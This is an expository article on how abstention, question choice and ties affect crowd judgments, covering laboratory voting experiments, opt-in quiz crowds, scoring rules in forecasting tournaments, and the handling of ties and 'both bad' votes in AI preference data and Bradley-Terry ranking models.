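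When the two jars were equally likely, uninformed students abstained 91 percent of the time. The group would be right about 76 percent of the time if every uninformed student guessed, and about 93 percent if they all abstained. In the second case, it would be wrong only when nobody had seen a coloured ball and the coin toss went the wrong way.

These students had no reason to prefer either jar, so they might have abstained without thinking about the other voters. Battaglini and colleagues therefore added computer votes that always went to the first jar. An uninformed student could now help by voting for the second jar, which cancelled one of the computer's votes and left more of the decision to the informed students.

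| Computer votes for the first jar | Uninformed students who abstained | Voted for the second jar | Predicted votes for the second jar |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 91% | 8% | 0% |
| 2 | 51% | 43% | 36% |
| 4 | 19% | 77% | 76% |

The students also voted this way, though less often, when the first jar was slightly more likely to be right. With four computer votes, 58 percent voted for the less likely jar and 4 percent for the more likely one. This is hard to explain unless many of them were thinking about when their vote would matter.

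When the first jar was more likely and there were no computer votes, in theory all uninformed students should have abstained, but 20 percent of them voted for the first jar. *Information Aggregation and Strategic Abstention in Large Laboratory Elections* (2008) found similar results in groups three times as large, with slightly more of these mistaken votes.

The students knew whether they were informed, because they had either seen a coloured ball or not. Outside the laboratory, people have to judge how much they know.

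### Letting people choose their questions

*Metacognitively Wise Crowds*, Stephen Bennett's doctoral thesis (Bennett, 2020), reprints a 2018 study in which he and three colleagues tested whether people choose which questions to answer well enough to improve a crowd's answers. They recruited 166 people on Mechanical Turk for the first experiment. Half received 100 easy general-knowledge questions and half received 100 hard ones, all with two options. Everyone rated the difficulty of all 100 questions in their set and answered 25 of them. One group chose five questions from each block of 20, while the other had to answer five that the researchers picked at random.

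A second experiment reused the easy questions and added a group whose members could answer as many as they liked. They answered 44 on average.

| Questions | Individual accuracy, assigned | Individual accuracy, chosen | Majority accuracy, assigned | Majority accuracy, chosen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 67.3% | 86.1% | 73.0% | 82.5% |
| Hard | 48.6% | 53.9% | 46.0% | 58.5% |
| Easy, second experiment, 25 chosen | 69.2% | 83.8% | 78.5% | 76.0% |
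| Easy, second experiment, any number chosen | 69.2% | 82.8% | 78.5% | 82.0% |

The evidence that choice improved majority votes is weaker than the first two rows suggest. Bennett used Bayes factors, which compare how well the data fit a real difference with how well they fit no difference. For majority accuracy, the data favoured a real difference by only about two to one on the easy questions and four to one on the hard ones. In the second experiment, they favoured no difference.

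The average accuracy per question is stronger evidence that people gave better answers to the questions they chose. Bennett calculated the share of correct answers to each question and averaged those shares, so popular questions counted no more than unpopular ones. This average rose from 67 to 79 percent on the easy questions and from 49 to 57 percent on the hard ones. In the second experiment it rose from 69 to 76 percent when people could answer any number, but the result was unclear when they had to choose 25. Unlike a majority vote, this measure doesn't automatically favour a larger crowd, which matters because the people who could answer any number gave about 1,590 answers and the assigned group gave 1,075.

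People mostly chose the same questions, so some questions got few answers or none. In the first experiment, nobody chose seven of the easy questions or one of the hard ones. Bennett gave the crowd half a point for each of these, as if it had tossed a coin. Bennett, Benjamin and Steyvers (2017), in *A Bayesian model of knowledge and metacognitive control*, instead counted the seven easy questions as wrong. The crowd that chose its questions still did better, 79 percent to 73 percent.

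### Choosing well or choosing easy questions

A person can raise their own accuracy by picking questions that everyone finds easy, but that doesn't help a crowd answer the rest. To rule out this effect, Bennett used difficulty ratings from people who had to answer assigned questions. For each question, he kept only the answers of people who had rated it below a certain difficulty, and compared them with an equal number of answers picked at random from everyone assigned that question. The answers from people who found the question easy were right more often.

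Both sides of this comparison used the same question, so its difficulty can't explain the gain. People evidently knew something about their own chances of being right beyond how hard the question was in general. However, the test relies on difficulty ratings, and someone who rates a question as easy might not choose to answer it.

Bennett, Benjamin and Steyvers also built a model of how people choose. It assumes that a person either believes they know the answer to a question or doesn't, with a probability that depends on the person's skill, θ, and the question's familiarity, η ("eta"):

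$$P(\text{believes they know})=\frac{1}{1+e^{-(\theta+\eta)}}$$

When people choose which questions to answer, they favour ones they believe they know but sometimes pick others. Their chance of being right depends on the question and on whether they believe they know the answer. On a misleading question, for instance, it could be 80 percent for people who believe they know the answer and 40 percent for people who don't.

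People who picked their own questions were right 86 percent of the time, and the others 67 percent. In the model, the two groups have nearly the same average skill, and the gap comes from how people chose. An analyst who ignored those choices would conclude that the first group knew much more. The model underestimates the gap, though, predicting accuracies of 79 and 67 percent.

The researchers then varied questions and people separately in simulations. When questions differed more in difficulty, people who could choose which to answer were right more often individually but did worse as a crowd, because everyone avoided the same hard questions. When people differed more in skill, crowds did better, and letting people choose became less risky because someone was more likely to answer a hard question.

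A collector who needs every question answered can combine the two methods. Bennett, Benjamin and Steyvers used the volunteers' answers wherever there were any and filled each gap with one forced answer from the assigned group. This mixed crowd did well across the whole set of questions.

### Questions that nobody can answer

If the option to abstain helps only when people recognise what they don't know, anyone collecting judgments would want to identify the people who do. Bennett tested for this ability with impossible questions, such as whether the main symptom of "Seradot's disease" is a fever or a rash. The disease doesn't exist, so the only good response is to skip the question.

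In the first experiment, 35 people on Mechanical Turk could answer or skip 94 ordinary questions and six impossible ones. They skipped only 43 percent of the impossible questions. Those who skipped more of them tended to be more accurate on the ordinary questions they answered, with a correlation of 0.48. The average share of correct answers was 73 percent for the whole crowd and 81 percent for the seven people who skipped all six impossible questions. The correlation was 0.58 in a second experiment with 32 people and 0.33 in older data from 92 Israeli students.

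Researchers can also choose a crowd by who answers ordinary test questions correctly, so Bennett compared the six impossible questions with 10,000 random sets of six ordinary ones. Selecting people who had skipped every impossible question produced more accurate answers than selecting with about two-thirds of the ordinary sets in the first experiment and about 98 percent in the second. The second figure comes from only two people, because no one else in that experiment skipped all six.

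These comparisons concern the average accuracy of individual people's answers, not the accuracy of the majority's answer. If two people are each right 88 percent of the time and settle disagreements with a coin toss, their joint answer is also right 88 percent of the time. If 31 people are each right 72 percent of the time and make independent errors, their majority is right more than 99 percent of the time. Real crowds share many errors, so the second figure is too optimistic, but a collector who keeps only the best few people can still get a worse verdict. Bennett's looser standard, which kept anyone who skipped at least two impossible questions, seems safer. It kept 21 people in the first experiment, with an average accuracy of 76 percent, and 15 in the second, with an average of 80 percent.

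### Confident mistakes

Abstention can make a crowd worse when the people who are sure are wrong. Suppose 100 people are asked whether Australia's capital is Sydney or Canberra. Twenty know it is Canberra, 30 are certain it is Sydney, and 50 are unsure but right 65 percent of the time. If everyone answers, about 52 or 53 people choose Canberra and the crowd is usually right. If the 50 abstain, Sydney wins by 30 votes to 20. Weighting answers by stated confidence would also reduce the influence of the unsure people, whose answers could correct the mistake.

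Bennett warns that a crowd that chooses which questions to answer may do worse than one forced to answer on questions like this, though he considers them rare. They may be more common on subjects chosen because many people hold a misconception about them. A collector can look for them by asking some questions with known answers and checking whether confident people are right more often.

When the answers aren't known, the collector can also ask people what they expect others to say, as in some methods that Bennett mentions. People who know that Australia's capital is Canberra often realise that many others will say Sydney, while those who believe it is Sydney expect most people to agree. If 40 percent of a crowd choose Canberra but the average prediction was 25 percent, Canberra's unexpected popularity is a sign that it may be right.

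### Shared mistakes

Volunteers may also have learned about a subject from the same source. For numerical estimates, Atwell and Twyman (2023), in *Metawisdom of the Crowd*, describe the problem with an identity:

$$\text{crowd error}=\text{average individual error}-\text{diversity}$$

Crowd error is the squared distance between the crowd's mean and the truth. Individual error is the average squared distance between each guess and the truth, and diversity is the average squared distance between each guess and the crowd's mean. Suppose a jar holds 100 sweets and two people guess 80 and 120. Each is off by 20, but their average is exactly right. They then read the same misleading hint and change their guesses to 88 and 92. Both guesses are now closer to the truth, but their average is off by 10.

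Atwell and Twyman found that crowds whose members chose what information to use were more accurate than crowds whose members got the same kinds of information at random. In their two experiments, 947 people predicted US inflation and 1,198 estimated the number of sweets in a bowl. People chose different kinds of information rather than all picking the most useful kind, and their errors partly cancelled out. But everyone gave an estimate, so the experiments don't show whether people who volunteer to answer a question make more varied errors than people who have to.

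### Answers missing for reasons tied to the answer

In Bennett's experiments, people mostly avoided questions they were likely to get wrong, so the missing answers did little harm. Missing answers do more harm when people on one side of a question are more likely to abstain than people on the other. *On Condorcet's Jury Theorem with Abstention* (2025) points out that Condorcet's theorem requires either that everyone votes or that the decision to vote is unrelated to which option a person prefers.

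Suppose 600 of 1,000 residents correctly believe that a dam is safe and 400 believe that it isn't. Only half of the first group vote, since they see little to worry about, but 80 percent of the second group vote. The result is 320 votes to 300 that the dam is unsafe. Asking more people makes this wrong result more certain, because the difference in turnout affects a large crowd as much as a small one.

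The collector can't detect the problem from the votes alone. Because 380 people didn't vote, the share who think the dam is safe could be anywhere from 30 to 68 percent. If the collector knew each side's turnout rate, they could divide that side's votes by it to recover the original 600 and 400, but those rates are usually unknown.

Abstentions can themselves be evidence about the correct answer. In the bullet study, examiners gave inconclusive answers more often when the bullets came from different guns. To use abstentions this way, whoever combines the judgments must know how often people abstain when each answer is true, and can estimate those rates from questions with known answers.

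Another solution is to require answers from a small random sample and let everyone else abstain. If 100 randomly chosen residents all had to say whether they thought the dam was safe, a majority would say yes about 98 percent of the time. Some of the forced answers might be guesses, but people's reasons for abstaining would no longer determine whose opinions counted.

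## Forecasting tournaments: probabilities and the choice of questions

Good Judgment Open, a public forecasting site, asked whether Prayut Chan-o-cha would cease to be prime minister of Thailand before 23 April 2021. Forecasters answered with a probability, so an unsure person did not have to choose between guessing and abstaining. Someone who expected him to stay but saw some risk could say 20 percent. But most forecasting tournaments also let people choose which questions to answer, and that choice affects who looks skilled.

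### The Brier score

Researchers usually judge probabilities with the *Brier score*. On a yes-or-no question, it is the squared difference between the forecast *q* and the outcome *o*, which is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't:

$$\text{Brier score} = (q-o)^2$$

Lower scores are better. A forecast of 20 percent scores 0.04 if the prime minister stays and 0.64 if he goes. Some researchers, including Atanasov and Himmelstein (2023) in *Talent Spotting in Crowd Prediction*, double these figures to give a scale from 0 to 2. The examples below use 0 to 1.

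Suppose the true probability of an event is *p* and a forecaster reports *q*. Aldous (2021), in *A Prediction Tournament Paradox*, gives the expected score:

$$p(1-q)^2+(1-p)q^2 = p(1-p)+(q-p)^2$$

The term *p*(1 − *p*) comes from chance, and no forecaster can reduce it. The other term is zero only when *q* equals *p*, so people get their best expected score by reporting what they believe. A rule with this property is a *proper scoring rule*.

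Some scoring rules look reasonable but are not proper. The *Scores FAQ* of Metaculus, one of the largest forecasting platforms, describes a rule that awards points equal to the probability a person gave to the actual outcome. Someone who thinks a die has a 17 percent chance of landing on six would expect to average 0.72 points by reporting 17 percent, but 0.80 by reporting 5 percent. Metaculus instead uses the logarithm of the probability given to the actual outcome, which is proper and penalizes confident mistakes more heavily than the Brier score does.

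A forecast of 50 percent has a Brier score of 0.25 whatever happens (lower scores are better). A forecaster who gives it is claiming that the event is as likely as not, which is different from saying "don't know". Someone who knows nothing about Thai politics may still know that a prime minister rarely leaves office within a given few months. If such events happen 5 percent of the time, a person who always says 5 percent will average about 0.05, a fifth of the score for always saying 50 percent.

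A 50 percent forecast also counts towards a person's average score, while a skipped question does not. The forecast scores 0.25, which worsens the average of a forecaster at 0.15. It affects the crowd's estimate too. If nine people say 10 percent and a tenth person says 50 because they have no idea, the mean rises from 10 to 14 percent.

A platform can make forecasting 50 percent worth the same number of points as skipping the question, much as a blind guess and a blank are worth the same on average under formula scoring. Metaculus's baseline score gives 0 for a forecast of 50 percent and 100 for a perfect one, and one of its rankings adds up these scores, so a 50 percent forecast and a skipped question both add nothing to the total. But only the 50 percent forecast enters the crowd's estimate.

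### How choosing questions changes a ranking

Suppose forecaster A answers five easy questions and five hard ones, while forecaster B answers only the easy ones.

| | Brier score on easy questions | Brier score on hard questions | Average over questions answered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forecaster A | 0.05 | 0.25 | 0.15 |
| Forecaster B | 0.07 | No forecasts | 0.07 |

B's average is less than half of A's, although A did better on every question that both answered. Nobody knows how B would have done on the questions B did not answer.

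Sempere and Lawsen (2021), in *Alignment Problems With Current Forecasting Platforms*, show that an average Brier score, where lower is better, can discourage even a perfect forecaster from answering. Someone who knows the true probability *p* expects a score of *p*(1 − *p*), which is highest when *p* is 50 percent. A forecaster with an average of 0.16 should therefore skip every question with a probability between 20 and 80 percent, because 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.16. A forecast between 40 and 60 percent would worsen that average whatever the outcome, because its best possible score is above 0.4², or 0.16.

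Forecasters can unintentionally distort a ranking by choosing which questions to answer. Dharmarathne, Hanea and Robinson (2021) note in *Improving the Computation of Brier Scores for Evaluating Expert-Elicited Judgements* that experts very often answer only the questions they feel comfortable with. This may be sensible, but it makes their average scores harder to compare.

### Scoring people against the crowd

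Many platforms compare each forecast with other people's forecasts on the same question. If the crowd scores 0.08 on the easy questions and 0.28 on the hard ones, A beats it by 0.03 on all ten questions and B beats it by 0.01 on five, so A now correctly ranks higher. Researchers may also divide the difference by the spread of scores on that question to get what Atanasov and Himmelstein call a standardised score.

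Sempere and Lawsen object that people can still gain by choosing which questions to answer if the platform averages these relative scores. When the crowd gives an event a 5 percent chance, someone who knows it won't happen can improve on the crowd's score by only 0.0025. Good forecasters tend to beat the crowd by 0.05 or more, they say, so answering this question would lower their average lead even if their forecast were perfect.

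Relative scores can also make uncertain questions more attractive. *Approaching Human-Level Forecasting with Language Models* (2024) tested an early AI forecasting system that could choose when to forecast. Lower scores are better. When the system answered only if the crowd's forecast was between 30 and 70 percent, it scored 0.238 against the crowd's 0.240. When it forecast on every question but only at the earlier dates, it scored 0.185 against 0.161. Answering only when the crowd was uncertain therefore gave the system a worse absolute score but put it narrowly ahead of the crowd.

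Adding up relative scores removes the incentive to protect an average, because any forecast expected to beat the crowd should raise the total. But it can reward copying, as when two people forecast 20 and 60 percent and a third submits their mean of 40 percent.

| Outcome | Average score of the two forecasters | Score for copying their mean |
|---|---|---|
| The event happens | 0.40 | 0.36 |
| The event doesn't happen | 0.20 | 0.16 |

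The copier beats the average score by 0.04 either way, without knowing anything about the event. Sempere and Lawsen prove that copying the mean never does worse than the average individual under the Brier score. They warn that copies make the crowd slower to respond to news, since each new forecast has to outweigh more old ones. In 2021, one of them ranked in Metaculus's top 50 and thought someone could reach the top 100 within months by always copying the crowd. Metaculus has since replaced the points system they described.

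A developer at Cultivate Labs, which builds the software for Good Judgment Open, replied to these criticisms online under the name BenRoesch. He argued that relative scores remove the need to force people to forecast on every question. A person who doesn't forecast gets zero, which is in effect the median score, and people have a reason to forecast wherever they can improve on the crowd. He also thought copying was pointless because it earned the same as not forecasting.

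The disagreement about copying depends on whether the platform compares forecasters with the crowd's median score or its average score. *A Note on Improving the Measurement of the Quality of Forecasts* (Schuler, Murmann and Beisemann, 2020) gives Cultivate's formula, which subtracts the median of all forecasters' scores each day. On a yes-or-no question, the person with the median forecast also has the median score, so copying that forecast gains nothing. Sempere and Lawsen's proof concerns a score that subtracts the average instead.

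BenRoesch's argument works for a ranking based on total scores, though such a ranking favours people with more time. Someone who beats the crowd by 0.01 on 200 questions finishes ahead of someone who beats it by 0.05 on 20. His argument is weaker for a platform that needs forecasts on every question. People who can choose their questions may neglect the same ones, as they did in Bennett's opt-in crowd experiments, and someone whose own research confirms the crowd's forecast gains no points for reporting it. BenRoesch acknowledged some problems with question choice but said that getting people to forecast at all had been a much bigger problem.

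### What Metaculus does with skipped questions

Metaculus now uses a *peer score*, which is 100 times the average difference between a person's log score and everyone else's on the same question. If three people give an event probabilities of 80, 50 and 40 percent and it happens, their peer scores are about +58, −12 and −46. Peer scores on a question always add up to zero.

In tournaments, Metaculus ranks people by the sum of their peer scores and gives them zero for any question they skip. Skipping earns the same score as an average performance, so someone who expects to do worse than average is better off not answering. Copying the crowd is usually better still. Metaculus's main crowd forecast is a median that gives recent forecasts more weight, and it tends to have a positive peer score because it is more accurate than most of the people in it. To limit copying, Metaculus hides this forecast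 when a question opens, usually for two or three days.

Metaculus awards prize money in proportion to the square of a person's total score, provided the total is positive. Someone who averages 10 points a question scores 200 points on 20 questions and 400 on 40, so answering twice as many questions earns four times the prize share. Metaculus says it squares the total to encourage people to forecast early and on every question.

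Squaring also rewards risk. A guaranteed total of 200 gives a squared score of 40,000, but an even chance of 0 or 400 gives 80,000 on average. A forecaster who cares only about the prize could therefore gain by exaggerating forecasts, even if this slightly lowered the expected total. Metaculus says its method is essentially proper when a tournament has enough independent questions. Luck then has less influence on the total, so a gamble on one question matters less.

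Metaculus also awards medals for average accuracy, so that people can do well without answering hundreds of questions. Sylvain (2023) explains in *Scores and medals* that when Metaculus ranked people by their average peer score, the winners had answered fewer than five questions and been very lucky. When it required at least 30 questions, the winners had all answered between 30 and 40. Metaculus therefore gave anyone who had answered fewer than 40 questions enough imaginary ones, each with a score of zero, to bring them up to 40.

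The current rule, in Metaculus' *Medals FAQ*, divides the sum of a person's peer scores by the total time their forecasts were active, with each question's full duration counted as one. A total time below 30 counts as 30. Someone who averages +60 on five full questions therefore gets 300/30 = 10, while someone who averages +15 on 60 full questions gets 900/60 = 15.

Requiring a minimum number of questions limits the advantage of a few lucky forecasts, but people above the minimum can still protect a high average by skipping questions. Metaculus has considered letting forecasters declare, before their first forecast on a question, whether it should count towards their average. They could then share a forecast without risking their rank. Because the choice would be irreversible, they couldn't drop a question after a bad result.

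### Filling in the missing forecasts

Another solution is to give every forecaster a score on every question. Sempere and Lawsen suggest either making everyone forecast or assuming that people agree with the crowd's median until they say otherwise. In the example with A and B, B would receive the crowd's score of 0.28 on each hard question. B's average would rise from 0.07 to 0.175, which is worse than A's 0.15.

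If the crowd forecast is the same, this produces the same ranking as adding up relative scores. The crowd's Brier score averages 0.18 over the ten questions. A beats it by a total of 0.30, or 0.03 a question, so A averages 0.15. B beats it by a total of 0.05, or 0.005 a question, so B averages 0.175. The difference is that leaving a bad crowd forecast uncorrected now visibly worsens a person's Brier score, which Sempere and Lawsen count as an advantage.

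Schuler and colleagues propose a harsher rule, which gives a missing forecast the worst possible score and puts more weight on errors made close to the outcome. Without those weights, B's average would be 0.535, but B could reduce it to 0.16 by entering 50 percent on the five hard questions. Forecasters could still skip questions, but nobody who cares about their score would. The platform would get more forecasts, but some would be entries of 50 percent from people who knew nothing, and someone who joined late would be scored as though they had been certain and wrong.

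Dharmarathne and colleagues recommend *multiple imputation*, which fills in each missing forecast several times with plausible values from a statistical model and combines the results. The spread of these values indicates how uncertain the missing forecast is. Standard versions assume that, given the recorded data, whether a forecast is missing does not depend on what it would have been. That is doubtful when people skip the questions they know least about. If B is good at economics and avoids military questions because B knows little about them, a model that learns only from B's economics forecasts will fill in military forecasts that are too accurate.

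### Estimating skill from accuracy and from choice

Analysts can also estimate skill without filling in forecasts. Item-response models, the family that includes the Rasch model used on the Dutch medical tests, can predict a degree of accuracy instead of a right or wrong answer. A simple version is

$$\text{expected accuracy} = a_j+\lambda_j\theta_i$$

where θ is the skill of forecaster *i*, *a* is the easiness of question *j*, and λ ("lambda") is how strongly performance on that question depends on skill. B's 0.07 would count for little on a question where nearly everyone did well.

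*Item Response Models of Probability Judgments* applied such a model to geopolitical forecasts, partly to compare people who had answered different questions at different times. Bo, Budescu and colleagues (2017), in *An IRT forecasting model*, used data from the Good Judgment Project, a research team that took part in a series of tournaments sponsored by the US government. The model's skill estimates from the first three years predicted forecasters' Brier scores in the fourth year better than their earlier Brier scores did. This is good evidence that adjusting for the questions helps, because the test used later forecasts.

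These models adjust for the difficulty of the questions people choose but normally ignore the choice itself. Merkle, Steyvers and colleagues (2017), in *A neglected dimension of good forecasting judgment*, extended an item-response model to include this choice and test whether it could improve estimates of skill. Good forecasters tended to select more questions than bad ones, a pattern the model could use. Merkle and colleagues concluded that data on question choice added useful information to the forecasts themselves.

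People's choices about whether to answer questions can be evidence of their skill. Suppose half of all newcomers are skilled, and that skilled people have a 55 percent chance of answering each question, while unskilled people have a 45 percent chance, independently of their other choices. If a newcomer answers eight of the first ten questions, the odds that they are skilled rise by a factor of (0.55/0.45)⁶, or about 3.3. The probability that they are skilled rises from 50 to 77 percent before any outcome is known. The same record would usually be weaker evidence in practice because real choices are not independent. For example, a person with a free weekend may answer ten questions at once.

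An average Brier score can therefore penalise behaviour that Merkle and colleagues found to be a sign of skill. Forecaster A answered twice as many questions as forecaster B and had the worse average. A model that accounted for question choice would correct for the harder questions and could also count A's willingness to answer them as evidence of skill.

The finding does not show that answering more questions makes people better forecasters. Skilled people may enjoy forecasting more, or practice may improve their forecasts. Atanasov and Himmelstein, who list question choice among many possible signs of skill, stress that the relationships they study are correlational. Answering more questions would also become a less useful sign of skill if a platform rewarded it, because unskilled people could then answer everything. Merkle and colleagues nevertheless suggest that their model could give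 forecasters a new incentive to participate.

### Rewards for coverage

A tournament can reward coverage directly. *Measuring Judgment Quality in Natural-Language Explanations* (2026) multiplied each forecaster's average accuracy by *n*/*N*, where *n* is the number of yes-or-no questions they answered in a season and *N* is the number available. An average is a sum divided by *n*, so the two *n*s cancel:

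$$\frac{\text{sum of scores}}{n}\times\frac{n}{N}=\frac{\text{sum of scores}}{N}$$

Multiplying by coverage is therefore the same as giving skipped questions a score of zero. Whether that is fair depends on what zero means. If it means average performance, a skipped question counts as an average forecast. With ordinary Brier scores, zero is a perfect score, so multiplying by coverage would reward skipping.

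Rewards for forecasting early can also go wrong. Sempere and Lawsen found that Good Judgment Open multiplied scores by the share of a question's life during which a person had an active forecast, but measured that life only up to the moment the answer became known. Suppose an event has a 10 percent chance of happening at the end of two weeks, and otherwise the question stays open for a year and resolves as "no". If the event happens, the first two weeks make up the whole score. If it doesn't, they count for only 2/52 of it. The best forecast for those two weeks is then

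$$\frac{0.1}{0.1+0.9\times\frac{2}{52}}\approx 74\%$$

although the true probability is 10 percent. A proper version would measure participation against the scheduled closing date. Good Judgment told Sempere and Lawsen that it already knew of the problem and that the platform used by its selected "superforecasters" had a proper rule.

### Would compulsory forecasting help?

If everyone has to answer the same questions, nobody can gain by choosing easy ones, but the ranking may still depend heavily on luck. Aldous simulated tournaments in which 300 people each forecast the same 100 events. In one version, forecasters' typical errors ranged from zero to 30 percentage points, and the winner was most likely to be about the 100th most accurate forecaster. The very best forecasters never won because they all made nearly the same forecasts and got nearly the same score, while some of the many less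 accurate people happened to err in the direction of what occurred.

The effect was weaker when even the best forecasters made larger errors. Aldous also assumed that people's errors were independent, which would not be true of real forecasters who read the same news. Still, requiring 100 answers from everyone doesn't guarantee that a tournament will identify its best forecasters.

Forecasters who must answer every question also have a reason to exaggerate if only the top few win prizes. In Sempere and Lawsen's simulations of a five-question tournament, a forecaster who knew the exact probabilities finished in the top three 13.5 percent of the time by reporting honestly and 16.2 percent of the time by distorting one forecast. Sempere and Lawsen suggest awarding prizes by a lottery in which better scores earn more tickets.

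None of the tournaments discussed here randomly assigned people to compulsory or optional forecasting. The experimental groups in *Hybrid Forecasting of Geopolitical Events* (2024), for example, differed in their access to data and statistical models' predictions. The evidence on question choice in real tournaments is therefore observational. Sempere and Lawsen's proofs show when forecasters benefit from skipping questions, but not how often they skip for that reason or how much this harms the crowd's forecasts.

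A tournament could test the effect of question choice by requiring a random half of its forecasters to answer every question and letting the other half choose. The second half would still have to answer a small set of randomly selected questions, so that individual skill could be compared fairly. If the compulsory rule drove many people away, those who remained might be unusually keen, so the organisers would need to report how many people left each group. They would also need to compare the groups' collective accuracy on all the questions, including those that few people chose to answer.

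## Ties, unsure labels and skipped comparisons in AI preference data

AI developers ask raters to read two chatbot replies to the same prompt and pick the better one, because no later event will settle the question, as it would for a forecast about whether a prime minister will leave office. The developers must decide what a rater may do when neither reply stands out.

Developers use these comparisons to train a *reward model* to give higher scores to the replies people chose than to the ones they rejected. They then train the AI system to write replies that score highly. *Direct preference optimization* (DPO), a common alternative, trains the AI system on the comparisons without a separate reward model. Public platforms use comparisons to rank AI models, much as chess federations rate players from game results.

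### The options raters get

In their 2017 paper *Deep reinforcement learning from human preferences*, which helped establish the method, Christiano and colleagues showed people pairs of short video clips of simulated robots and games. People could prefer either clip, call the two equally good, or say that they could not compare them. The researchers counted a tie as half a preference for each clip and left out of the training data any pair that people could not compare.

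Meta gave raters less room to express doubt when it collected comparisons for its Llama 2 models in 2023. Raters had to choose one of two replies and then say whether it was significantly better, better, slightly better, or "negligibly better / unsure". The last label covered both raters who saw a tiny difference and raters who could not tell which reply was better. *Reward Learning From Preference With Ties* notes that conventional datasets for training reward models do not allow ties.

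On Chatbot Arena, a public website for comparing AI models, a visitor writes a prompt and reads replies from two anonymous models. The visitor can then choose either reply, call a tie, or reject both as bad, an option the site added in April 2023. Chen, Zheng and Zhu (2026), in *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier*, report that 18.7 percent of votes between May 2023 and August 2024 were ties and 17.0 percent were "both are bad", so more than a third of votes named no winner. None of the four options means "unsure". LMArena, the company that now runs the site, tells visitors there is "no pressure to vote if you're unsure", but the votes alone don't show how many people had no answer. The same problem arises when a survey lets people skip a question without telling them they can.

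NVIDIA's *Arena*, a separate tool for comparing captions, videos and other outputs, gives raters seven options. They can strongly or mildly prefer either output, call a tie, mark both as bad, or skip the comparison.

| | Equally good | Both bad | Unsure or unable to compare |
|---|---|---|---|
| Christiano and colleagues | Yes | No | "Cannot compare" |
| Llama 2 | No | No | Must choose, then mark "negligibly better / unsure" |
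| Chatbot Arena | Yes | Yes | Leave without voting |
| NVIDIA | Yes | Yes | Skip |

Analysts can lose these distinctions even when the interface keeps them. Stanford AIMS Lab's *Arena 140K*, a version of a recent Arena dataset with 128,287 comparisons, codes a win as 1, a tie as 0.5, and both a loss and a "both bad" vote as 0, so a 0 alone doesn't show whether the voter preferred the other reply or rejected both.

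### Four answers to keep apart

Suppose someone asks two AI models whether two common painkillers are safe to take together. A rater comparing their answers could decline to pick a winner for any of four reasons.

| Rater's answer | Example | What the collector can conclude |
|---|---|---|
| Equally good | Both replies are correct and clear | The replies should have similar scores |
| Both bad | Both replies recommend a dangerous dose | Neither is acceptable, though one may be worse |
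| Unsure | The replies contradict each other, and the rater doesn't know which is right | Someone with medical knowledge should compare them |
| Cannot compare | One reply is more complete and the other is easier to follow, and the rater can't weigh these against each other | The replies differ in ways that matter, so separate ratings for completeness and clarity may help |

"Equally good" and "both bad" are judgments about the replies, whereas "unsure" and "cannot compare" are abstentions. Treating an abstention as a tie can teach the reward model to give a correct medical answer and a wrong one the same score, because a rater who doesn't know which is right may click "tie". *Investigating Non-Transitivity in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025) includes a prompt that invites this mistake by telling an AI judge to use one label both for outputs of equal quality and for cases where it can't decide.

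Disagreement between raters is different from a tie, but averaging can hide the difference. If five people strongly prefer one reply and five strongly prefer the other, the average is 50 percent, the same as if all ten had called a tie. Xu, T.Y.S.S and Plank (2025), in *Position*, argue for keeping each rater's answer so that analysts can tell these cases apart. They cite an analysis of two public preference datasets where raters disagreed on more than 30 percent of examples and pure error explained fewer than a quarter of the disagreements.

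### Why "both bad" is not a kind of tie

Voters choose a tie by comparing two replies with each other, but they choose "both are bad" by comparing the replies with their own standard. Chen and colleagues describe a voter who rejects both replies when even the better one falls below a threshold. If the voter rates the replies 3 and 1 out of 10 and has a threshold of 4, they click "both are bad" even though they clearly prefer the first.

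That threshold can change over time. Chen and colleagues studied 1,260,967 votes on pairs of models whose versions stayed fixed. For the same pair, the share of "both are bad" votes rose by 1.71 percentage points a month, while the share of ties showed no clear trend. The "both are bad" share rose in each of the 14 pairs with the most votes in both an early and a late period, from 15.5 to 23.3 percent overall. Voters who picked a winner in 2024 chose the stronger model as often at the end of the period as at the start.

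Harder prompts could also produce more rejections. Adjusting for the prompts' language, subject and difficulty barely changed the rise in rejections, but the data did not include the prompts themselves, so the adjustment may have missed some changes in what people asked. The researchers also found the rise when they compared votes from the same network address over time, which suggests that individual voters became harder to please as they got used to better AI.

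A platform that merged "both bad" votes with ties would have seen its tie rate climb and might have concluded that the models were becoming more alike. NVIDIA instead lowers both models' ratings after a "both bad" vote. This uses the information in the vote, but if standards rose as they did on Chatbot Arena, a model that people judged mostly in later months would lose more points than an equally good model they had judged earlier. Chen and colleagues show that a platform can correct for the shift in standards by tracking verdicts on other, unchanged models.

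### Fitting ties into the Bradley–Terry model

Most reward models and rankings rely on the *Bradley–Terry model*, which gives each output a positive strength. If the strengths of A and B are *a* and *b*, then

$$P(\text{A wins})=\frac{a}{a+b},\qquad P(\text{B wins})=\frac{b}{a+b}$$

An output with twice the strength of another wins two-thirds of the time. A reward model's score is the natural logarithm of an output's strength, so the chance that one output beats another depends only on the difference between their scores. The two outputs' chances of winning always add up to 1, which leaves no probability for a tie or an abstention.

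Analysts who use Bradley–Terry must therefore drop ties or turn them into something else. Arena's *FAQ* confirms that the site ranks AI models with Bradley–Terry, and LMArena's *Arena-Rank* describes the code, but neither mentions a separate model of ties. *Drawing Conclusions from Draws* (Tang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) explains that Chatbot Arena's earlier method treated a draw as a simultaneous win and loss, which pulls the two ratings closer together.

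Suppose 100 people compare A and B. A wins 40 times, B wins 20 times, and 40 people call a tie. If the analyst drops the ties, A wins 40 of 60 comparisons, or 67 percent, and A's strength is twice B's. If each tie counts as half a vote for each side, A gets 60 of 100 votes, and the ratio of strengths falls to 1.5 to 1. Dropping ties hides how many people called a tie, since A would have the same 67 percent win rate if it had won two comparisons, lost one and tied 97.

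Davidson's 1970 extension of the model adds a term for ties:

$$P(\text{A wins})=\frac{a}{a+b+\nu\sqrt{ab}},\qquad P(\text{tie})=\frac{\nu\sqrt{ab}}{a+b+\nu\sqrt{ab}}$$

In Davidson's model, the parameter ν ("nu") sets how common ties are, and ν = 0 gives the Bradley–Terry model. With *a* = 2, *b* = 1 and ν = √2, the denominator is 2 + 1 + √2 × √2 = 5, so A wins 40 percent of the time, B wins 20 percent and 40 percent are ties. These percentages match the votes exactly and keep the two-to-one ratio of A's wins to B's.

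| Treatment of the 40 ties | Ratio of strengths | Predicted results (A wins, tie, B wins) |
|---|---|---|
| Drop them | 2 to 1 | 67%, 0%, 33% |
| Count half a vote for each side | 1.5 to 1 | 60%, 0%, 40% |
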